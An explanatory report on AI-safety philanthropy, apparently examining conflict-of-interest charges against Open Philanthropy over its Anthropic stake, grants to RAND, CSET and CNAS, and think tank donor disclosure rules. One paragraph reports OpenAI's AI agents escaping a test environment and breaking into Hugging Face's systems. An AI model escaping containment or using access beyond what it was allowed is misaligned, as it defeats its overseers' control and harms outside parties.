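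Some critics accuse Open Philanthropy of regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage.

1. Strict rules on advanced AI favor the largest developers, because smaller competitors cannot afford to comply.
2. Anthropic is one of the largest developers, so its shares rise in value, and the funder gains.
3. The funder's grantees recommend such rules.
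4. The grants therefore serve the funder's investment, whatever the grantees themselves believe.

The conclusion needs all three of the other claims, and each is only partly true.

Whether strict rules favor large developers depends on the rule. The 2023 reporting requirement placed some burden on Anthropic but none on startups. The pre-release review that Alstott proposed, which Biden's order left out, would have been hardest on small companies.

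A rule can also favor one large company over another. Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous abilities, so a law requiring such tests would cost it less than it would cost a rival that does none. Limits on chip exports are a clearer case, because they hold back Chinese developers and require nothing of American ones. Anthropic's support for these limits fits both its interests and its stated concern about national security.

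Political spending suggests that the industry disagrees about who benefits from binding rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose allied political committees support candidates who favor such rules. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes them. If binding rules protected every large developer, Greg Brockman would have little reason to fund a campaign against them.

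The question of whether the funder gains was simpler before 2025, when Moskovitz and Tuna owned the shares. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures gave CSET, RAND, CNAS and Horizon about $182 million, more than a third of what the stake was reportedly worth when the couple gave it away. That would have made no sense as an investment strategy, but this is only partly reassuring, because most of the money had already been set aside for charity, while any profit on the shares would have gone to the couple. Still, they already planned to give away most of their wealth, and in 2023, when the gifts to RAND began, Anthropic was a much smaller company with an uncertain future.

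Since the transfer, the couple can no longer profit personally from selling the shares, apart from any tax benefit of the gift. A financial interest remains, just as a charity that owns shares in a drug company has a reason to want the drug approved even if it spends every dollar on patients. If a new law raised Anthropic's value by 1 percent, a stake of $8 billion would gain $80 million, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy gave RAND for AI and emerging technology. This interest is much larger now than when the disputed grants were made.

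Grantees may be affected too. If they believe their next grant depends on Anthropic's share price, they might criticize the company gently, criticize OpenAI harshly or prefer rules that Anthropic can easily meet. They could do this without being told to, and without consciously deciding to.

The claim that the grantees recommend such rules is the easiest to check. Alstott recommended outside review of advanced models, and CSET researchers recommended mandatory reporting of AI incidents and limits on exports of chipmaking machines. But CSET also published Jack Corrigan's warning about the market power of large technology companies, and RAND's proposals for protecting models from theft would be expensive for Anthropic to follow.

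The order of events weakens the critics' argument. Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI in 2015 and created CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. CSET's main brief on chips appeared in January 2021, months before Anthropic announced its first investors. The shares cannot be the reason for those grants or that advice. They could have been a reason to continue the funding, and RAND's gifts started two years after the investment. But by then the funder had held the same views for seven years.

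A weaker version of the critics' argument is still worth taking seriously. Moskovitz believed that AI was dangerous, so he paid for policy research and invested in a company that promised to be careful. That shared motive explains most of what the critics see as a scheme. But the investment has since become so valuable that the funder might be slow to notice if Anthropic stopped deserving its support, and the people best placed to point this out may be hoping for the funder's grants.

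### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's lead AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting startups. Dario Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic wanted a single federal standard, and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. His reply is a good answer on the California law, but it does not address laws without such an exemption.

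The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks, a venture capitalist, had kept more than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI, many of which might benefit from lighter regulation. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. By the standard that critics apply to Moskovitz, Sacks's holdings should count against his argument too, although neither man's investments show that he is wrong.

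Press investigations made the same charge against the funder. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner linked the chip controls to Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic through CSET and its former staff at the White House. It acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that such ties do not mean a donor dictated anyone's opinions. That caveat greatly weakens the claim of a conflict, but the newspaper's point that rich donors' views get more attention still holds.

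In September the criticism moved from policy to the groups that evaluate AI and report on it. Bass called for Congress to investigate what he called the "Anthropic Network". He said it included METR and the Tarbell Center, which places journalists who cover AI. He argued that these groups need Anthropic's shares to rise because the shares fund them, and that their warnings help the company by making regulation more likely. Three days later the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

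Bass went too far in writing that METR, as an evaluator, was "on Anthropic's payroll". METR also had money from the Audacious Project, so it would not necessarily collapse if Anthropic did. The claim that these groups cannot afford to harm the company is also hard to reconcile with their leaders' views. According to the *New York Times* article, many people who run nonprofits that Moskovitz funds are disturbed that the stock market will push companies like Anthropic to neglect safety.

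Bass's broader worry about independence is harder to dismiss, as a case involving OpenAI shows. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood $36.6 million. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to TNW. A funder linked to a large stake in Anthropic was therefore helping to pay for the closest thing to an outside audit of Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI chose the investigators, which suggests that it trusted them, but few other qualified groups exist.

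Berger did not dispute these facts in his interview with Semafor, which TNW reports. He defended the arrangement by saying that philanthropy can move faster than government and that, with AI companies, "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". He added, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." That is true of Coefficient Giving's funding so far, which has come overwhelmingly from Facebook shares. His argument about speed is a sound reason for philanthropists to pay for testing until governments can, but it doesn't settle whether this philanthropist should own part of a company being tested, or give through a charity that does.

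The critics' side is also well funded. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network that argues that regulation entrenches large companies and helps China. Gage counts $27.9 million in spending on the 2026 elections by political committees on the network's side, and $44.4 million by committees that favor stricter rules or oppose the AI industry's influence. The second group includes teachers' unions and Democratic donors as well as Anthropic, so the $44.4 million is not a measure of Anthropic's spending.

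Some of the harshest attacks came from people who share Open Philanthropy's concerns. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI by itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wants to create a "race to the top on safety" in which AI companies compete to be careful. These critics object to the shares for the opposite reason to Sacks and Bass. They fear that money from Anthropic will make the safety movement too lenient toward the company, whereas Sacks thought the company was too eager for regulation.

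Moskovitz partly agreed with them. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the *New York Times*, adding that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. An investor who wanted the highest possible price would hardly say so on the day the company went public, but Moskovitz had given his shares away and did not personally stand to lose money by saying it. The nonprofit could sell its shares or, if they carry votes, use them to press for a slowdown. Because the couple will not say which nonprofit it is, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has done either.

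## What think tanks disclose about their donors

American law lets most charities, including think tanks, keep their donors' names private. The same law allows Moskovitz and Tuna to decline to name the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares. The public knows about Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks mostly because the funder and some recipients chose to publish records, which vary widely in how much they reveal.

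### What the law makes public

Most think tanks are public charities or part of one, and public charities file a Form 990 every year, a tax return that anyone can read. A RAND return posted by the news organization ProPublica lists RAND's mission, its 2,296 employees and its total income from contributions and grants. Charities also give the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) the names of their large donors, but they can leave them out of the public copy.

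Private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company, have to disclose more. The IRS's *Form 990-PF* (2025), the return they file, requires them to report the total they paid in grants and list each grant's recipient, purpose and amount. They also have to name their own donors. Outsiders can therefore often trace a grant through the foundation's return when the think tank publishes nothing. The exact figures for Good Ventures' payments to CNAS come from such returns. If the nonprofit with the Anthropic shares is a private foundation, its return will eventually show who donated them.

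Donor-advised funds make donors harder to trace. The donor gives money or shares to a public charity such as the National Philanthropic Trust, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. The charity legally owns the money and makes the grants in its own name. Its tax return lists each grant's recipient and amount, but not who recommended it. Horizon's largest payment for 2024 is an example.

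There is a serious case for confidentiality, but it is much stronger for someone who sends $500 to a protest group than for a donor who pays for advice on federal policy. People who give to unpopular causes may fear harassment, and in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their largest donors. Even Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns for compulsory disclosure by think tanks, has warned that repressive governments could misuse such a rule, in a post collected in Transparify's *Featured Five-Star Transparency*.

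Think tank staff often testify to Congress. A speaker in the Quincy Institute's 2025 webinar *Think Tank Funding in America* counted experts from seven foreign policy think tanks at hearings in a single week. House committees ask these witnesses to complete a "Truth in Testimony" form, which covers money from federal agencies and foreign governments related to the subject of the hearing, but not grants from American foundations. When Matheny testified to the House Science Committee in June 2023, the form covered RAND's federal contracts but not the $5.5 million that Open Philanthropy had given RAND two months earlier.

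Witnesses can disclose more than the House form requires. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute named Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics as donors when he testified about a Pentagon drone program in 2023. According to the Quincy Institute, many witnesses ignore the form, and some avoid it by testifying in a personal capacity. The Senate has no such form, so Alstott and Murdick did not have to file one when they testified there in September 2023, and neither did Toner in 2026.

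A firm that lobbies officials for a company must register and list the bills it works on, but a think tank researcher who briefs the same officials usually does not have to. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, argues that this difference could make funding think tanks as valuable to a donor as funding lobbyists.

### Senator Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

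The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is the strictest of these laws, but it covers only people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, company or other "foreign principal". They must register with the Justice Department and disclose their activities. On November 21, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) should have registered. GovAI is a British nonprofit that grew out of the Oxford center Allan Dafoe directed.

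According to the text Cruz quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, an organization has to register if it meets two conditions:

1. It acts as the agent of a foreign principal, which means that the principal directs it, controls it or pays for a major part of its activities.
2. It engages in political activities in the United States for that principal. These include anything meant to influence officials or the public on American policy.

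Cruz had good evidence for the second condition. GovAI had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI and, he wrote, lobbied policymakers in Washington. It was about to hold a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute, and a draft federal guideline on misuse of AI models cited GovAI's work several times.

Cruz's evidence on the first condition was thin. He pointed out that GovAI's leaders lived in Britain, most of its directors were foreign citizens and it had "research collaborations" with the British institute. None of this shows that the British government directed or paid for GovAI's work in the United States. Cruz may have meant instead that GovAI was itself the foreign principal and its staff were the agents. That reading fits the text better, but it could also cover a foreign university whose professors brief Congress. The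 act exempts purely academic work, though the exemption might not extend to lobbying. Cruz's argument was unclear because he called GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent" but said it should register, which is the agent's duty.

In FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*, GovAI said it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate if required. Cruz wanted the Justice Department's records by December 12, and the department did not immediately respond to FedScoop's questions. The Quincy Institute, which favors far more disclosure, has criticized the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) as vague enough to use as a political weapon. It cites members of Congress who accused the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, of being an agent of China because it had dealt cordially with Chinese officials. Cruz's letter has a similar weakness, since it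 treats foreign contacts as evidence of foreign control.

FARA would not have revealed Open Philanthropy's grants to Washington think tanks, because the funder is American. The proposed Think Tank Transparency Act would require think tanks to disclose foreign government donors, according to Responsible Statecraft. Quincy's proposal would cover every corporation and government that gives more than $10,000, but not foundations or individuals. Neither proposal would require think tanks to disclose grants from Open Philanthropy or from Moskovitz and Tuna personally.

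### Ratings for voluntary disclosure

Because the law requires so little disclosure, outside groups rate what think tanks choose to publish. One of them, Transparify, began in 2013 and is based in the country of Georgia. Its *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2016?* (2016) covered 200 organizations in 47 countries. Two raters separately examined each think tank's website, and a further review settled disagreements.

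| Stars | What the think tank publishes |
|---|---|
| Five | All donors, with the amounts they gave for particular projects |
| Four | Donors above $5,000 in at least four ranges; no more than 15 percent anonymous |
| Three | All or most donors, in two or three broad ranges |
| Two | All or many donors, with little or no financial information |
| One | Some donors |
| None | Nothing relevant or up to date |

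RAND, CNAS, Brookings and the Heritage Foundation each received four stars, and the American Enterprise Institute received one. Transparify gave no stars to the Open Society Foundations, whose Think Tank Fund had paid for the report. That rating is better evidence of Transparify's independence than a policy statement would be.

The ratings depend on honest lists, because raters who look only at websites can judge how detailed a list is but cannot easily tell whether it is complete. In 2016 Transparify gave four stars to the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. A year later it created a new category, "deceptive", for the institute, whose website had not revealed its largest donor.

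The five university centers in Transparify's original American sample, including Harvard's Belfer Center and Stanford's Hoover Institution, received only one or two stars each. University centers don't file their own tax returns and have less reason to publish separate accounts of their income. CSET opened after Transparify's last broad round of ratings in 2018, but it groups its donors by donation size, so it would probably have scored better than those five.

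The Quincy Institute's tracker rates think tanks' donor transparency from zero to five stars, based on five questions. A think tank earns one star each for publishing a donor list, updating it every year, and having no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more. It earns two more for giving exact donation amounts, or one more for sorting donations into at least four ranges. In the first edition, nine of 50 think tanks had four or five stars, 23 had one to three, and 18 had none.

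CNAS got four stars again. RAND is not among the nine because its current web page names donors and is kept up to date, but gives neither amounts nor ranges, so RAND could earn three stars at most. On Transparify's scale, the page would probably earn only two stars, down from the four RAND got in 2016. RAND may have published ranges then, or Transparify may have counted other documents.

A think tank with only one donor can still score highly. The Berggruen Institute gets all its money from one trust and received a top rating for disclosing this. Its chief operating officer told Quincy that having a single committed donor protects the institute from outside influence, which is nearly the opposite of RAND's argument for having many funders. Both arguments are reasonable, but Berggruen's works only if the donor's own influence is not a concern.

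Besides omitting foundations, Quincy's Think Tank Funding Tracker excludes money that came to light only through leaks or investigative reporting. It lists at least $1 million to RAND from Pentagon contractors since 2019, although RAND refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Pentagon. The two may be consistent, because Quincy's list of contractors includes companies such as IBM and the drug maker Merck, which mostly do other things.

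In 2016 Transparify's director, Hans Gutbrod, wrote that "transparency appears to be a one-way street", since few think tanks that had started disclosing their funding had stopped. He named the Center for American Progress as one of three major American think tanks that had joined the transparent group that year. In 2025 it announced that it would stop disclosing its donors, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US think tanks are the world's least transparent*. Only 35 percent of the North American think tanks in a survey that year disclosed their funding sources, compared with 67 percent in Asia and 58 percent in Africa, according to On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025). The survey reached 335 think tanks worldwide and counted only those that replied, so the regional figures are rough.

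### Reading RAND's accounts for 2025

RAND publishes more than the law requires, including audited accounts and a list of funders. In July 2026, it also posted its fiscal 2025 tax return on its website (RAND 2026). Its fiscal 2025 revenue, excluding subcontracts and RAND-initiated research, was $469.7 million.

| Source | Fiscal 2025 revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | $334.2 million | 71.2% |
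| Contributions | $59.2 million | 12.6% |
| Foundations | $32.2 million | 6.9% |
| All others | $44.1 million | 9.4% |

By these figures, RAND is mainly a government contractor and gets little of its money from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's discretionary gifts averaged about $15 million a year from 2023 to 2025, or roughly 3 percent of RAND's 2025 revenue. A defender of RAND could fairly argue that 3 percent of income is too small a share to change any institution's conclusions.

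RAND publishes the share of its revenue that comes from gifts only for the whole institution, which is misleading for the work in dispute. It says that donors support much of the research at CAST, its AI and security center, but it does not publish the center's budget. A center that spends $30 million a year could depend entirely on gifts, and those gifts would still make up only about 6 percent of RAND's revenue. Much of the rest comes from other work, such as Army studies of recruiting or federal studies of health care.

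RAND's audited *Consolidated Financial Statements* list the unspent money that donors have restricted to particular purposes. The balance for global and emerging risks, the division in which RAND built CAST, rose from $8.6 million in September 2024 to $18.6 million a year later, the most of any research area. RAND held $2.9 million for health care policy and $1.0 million for education, both large research fields at RAND. These are balances, not annual budgets, but they suggest that donors matter far more to this division than to most of RAND.

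The same accounts list contributions of $96.7 million for the year, not $59.2 million, and total revenue of $555.7 million. Accounting rules explain at least part of the gap. An auditor counts an unconditional promise in the year the donor makes it, even if the money arrives over several years. Contributions counted this way were only $32.7 million the year before, so one or two large pledges can change the total considerably.

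At the end of the fiscal year, a single donor accounted for about 68 percent of unpaid pledges to RAND, or roughly $35 million. RAND does not name the donor, and readers have no way to find out who it is. Open Philanthropy's published awards to RAND in that fiscal year total $12.5 million, so either the donor was someone else or the public records omit a large commitment.

RAND's funding page names everyone who gave at least $100,000 but omits amounts, so readers can't tell a $100,000 gift from a $35 million one. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures is on the list, although Good Ventures' website lists the May 2025 gift. The funder appears once, under unrestricted gifts, as "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)". The money probably went through a donor-advised fund at the trust, and anyone who searched the list for Good Ventures would have missed it.

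RAND deserves credit for naming the recommender in parentheses, which the law did not require. It named no recommender in a second entry for the National Philanthropic Trust, under gifts for particular purposes, or in the entries for Vanguard Charitable, Fidelity Charitable and DAFgiving360, all of which manage donor-advised funds. The people behind those gifts may have asked for privacy. The list also runs a year behind, so someone who read a RAND report in the autumn of 2025 had to wait until October 2026 to see who was giving at the time.

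### CSET and the funder's database

CSET's finances are harder to examine than RAND's because its income and spending are part of Georgetown's. The public can look up what RAND spent on research, what it has left and how much one donor owes it, but can't find the same figures for CSET. However, Open Philanthropy, CSET's largest donor, published the amount and date of each grant, so the $105.25 million it gave CSET is unusually well documented for American think tank funding.

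| Institution | Own tax return | What its donor list gives | Where Open Philanthropy's exact amounts appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Yes | Names, no amounts | Funder's database |
| CNAS | Yes | Names in ranges | Funder's database; Good Ventures' tax returns |
| CSET | No, part of Georgetown's | Names in ranges | Funder's database |

For all three, the funder's database is the main source of exact figures. Few other donors to think tanks publish anything similar. The Quincy Institute had to use the recipients' donor lists to work out that Northrop Grumman gave think tanks more than $1.1 million in 2024. Critics of Open Philanthropy have been able to write about its grants in detail partly because it publishes them.

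Still, the funder decides what goes into the database and how much to explain. An outsider can check an entry against a tax return if Good Ventures paid the grant, but not if the money went through a donor-advised fund. The explanations have also become much shorter since the CSET grant of 2019. The database is good evidence of how much the funder gave and when, but it is often poor evidence of the funder's reasons.

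### Whether money changes what think tanks write

Disclosure would matter less if donors had no effect on think tanks' conclusions. Researchers have used several methods to study whether they do, and these methods differ in how well they distinguish donors who change a think tank's conclusions from donors who fund think tanks that already agree with them.

Interviews can show how donor pressure works. Egeland and Pelopidas, who studied funding for nuclear policy research, heard from a grant manager that recipients know they may get nothing next time if they are "very disloyal". A former analyst told them that "what we were producing was not research, it was a kind of propaganda". These accounts are firsthand, but people with a grievance may be more willing to talk.

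Leaked drafts and emails can show how a think tank changed a text before publishing it, and the Quincy Institute's brief describes two cases. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Center for American Progress drafted a statement that called for consequences for Saudi Arabia. The center had previously received more than $500,000 a year from the United Arab Emirates, a Saudi ally. After an email exchange with its own security experts, it replaced the demand with a call for further steps to "reassess" the relationship. The Atlantic Council, which also had Emirati money, let the Emirati ambassador comment on a draft report about Iran. The author accepted some small changes but kept the main argument. Cases like these reach the public because they are embarrassing, so they are not a fair sample.

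Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found that 21 of the 27 think tanks with identifiable donors received money from the defense sector. In articles about American military involvement in Ukraine, the media cited think tanks with defense funding seven times as often as those without it. But there were three and a half times as many think tanks with defense funding as without, so if the citations cover the same 27, the average think tank with defense funding was cited about twice as often as the average one without. Large and famous think tanks probably attract both reporters and contractors, which could account for some of the remaining difference. The study did not test whether the citations changed anyone's views.

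Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka argued in 2022 that, across the whole field, scholars who support the existing nuclear order get funding and access to policymakers, while those who reject it do not. Much of the evidence on Open Philanthropy's grants is more consistent with this kind of selection than with pressure on authors.

The weakest method is to match a think tank's donors with its opinions. Responsible Statecraft notes that the Center for Strategic and International Studies praised the Golden Dome missile defense plan, and that five companies eligible for contracts on it had each given the center at least $250,000. This is a good reason to name the donors in the report, but it is poor evidence that the donations produced the praise, because a think tank that has long favored missile defense would attract those donors anyway. Quincy went further in March 2026, suggesting that its funding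 figures "might explain" why many think tanks supported the war with Iran. But the American Enterprise Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, two of the war's supporters that it criticized most sharply, do not publish their donors, so its figures could not explain their position.

Studies that use the timing of grants do better, but they require dated records. Bertrand and colleagues had such records because corporate foundations report their grants. Most think tanks do not publish the dates of the grants they receive, but Open Philanthropy publishes the dates of the grants it makes.

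Such a study of the funder's grants would be feasible. Researchers could collect everything that CNAS and RAND published on AI for several years before and after their first grants, remove the names and dates, and have readers score each report's view of accident risk or export controls. They could then compare the changes with those at similar think tanks that received nothing from the funder, since think tanks across Washington wrote more about AI after ChatGPT appeared. The method would not work for CSET, which did not exist before the funder's first grant to it. It would also work less well for RAND, where a gift supports a program and readers often cannot tell which reports it paid for.

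### The safeguards and how to check them

Think tanks respond to doubts about their donors with fairly standard assurances. RAND says its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias regardless of the sponsor. New America, a Washington think tank with one of the most detailed donor lists, told Responsible Statecraft that its supporters do not direct or influence its work "in any way". Outsiders can test some of these claims much more easily than others.

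RAND sends its reports to reviewers before publication and sometimes names them, as it did for its report on stealing AI models. One of that report's reviewers was from CNAS, and a reviewer from an organization with different donors would have been more reassuring. RAND could also publish the reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, as some scientific journals do, so that readers could see whether anyone had challenged the main assumptions.

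To show that donors do not approve the work they fund, CNAS could publish the standard wording of the condition that leaves it in control of whatever a gift pays for, and a funder could publish its agreements. Donors may still comment on work without having the right to approve it. Barry Pavel, then a senior official at the Atlantic Council, said that corporate and government partners gave opinions on drafts, which staff passed on to authors, but that foundations "don't really weigh in like that". His account supports funders such as Open Philanthropy, although it is one person's experience at one institution. Acknowledgments are the easiest place to look for donor comments. Those in RAND's report on AI models, for example, mention Karnofsky.

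RAND has more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors, so it could survive the loss of almost any one of them. For a particular report, the relevant figure is the largest donor's share of the budget of the center that wrote it. Tax filings allow a rough estimate of that share for the CNAS technology program, which Open Philanthropy may have largely funded. RAND could publish the figure for CAST each year.

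The Heritage Foundation says it stopped taking money from the defense industry. The America First Policy Institute says it accepts nothing from corporations, governments or foreign entities. Such claims are hard to verify without a full list of donors, and the America First Policy Institute does not publish one.

The most persuasive safeguard is a record of publishing findings that donors would rather not read and keeping their support afterward. RAND's finding that chatbots had not helped people plan biological attacks is one example, since Open Philanthropy's gifts continued. Outsiders cannot tell how typical this is, because RAND's usual wording keeps them from listing every report the gifts paid for and counting the conclusions that went against the funder's views. A report that credits "gifts from RAND supporters" could have been funded by any of dozens of people and foundations, including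 some with no interest in AI. Naming the donors in each report would take RAND little effort and would let readers weigh the advice when they use it instead of a year later.
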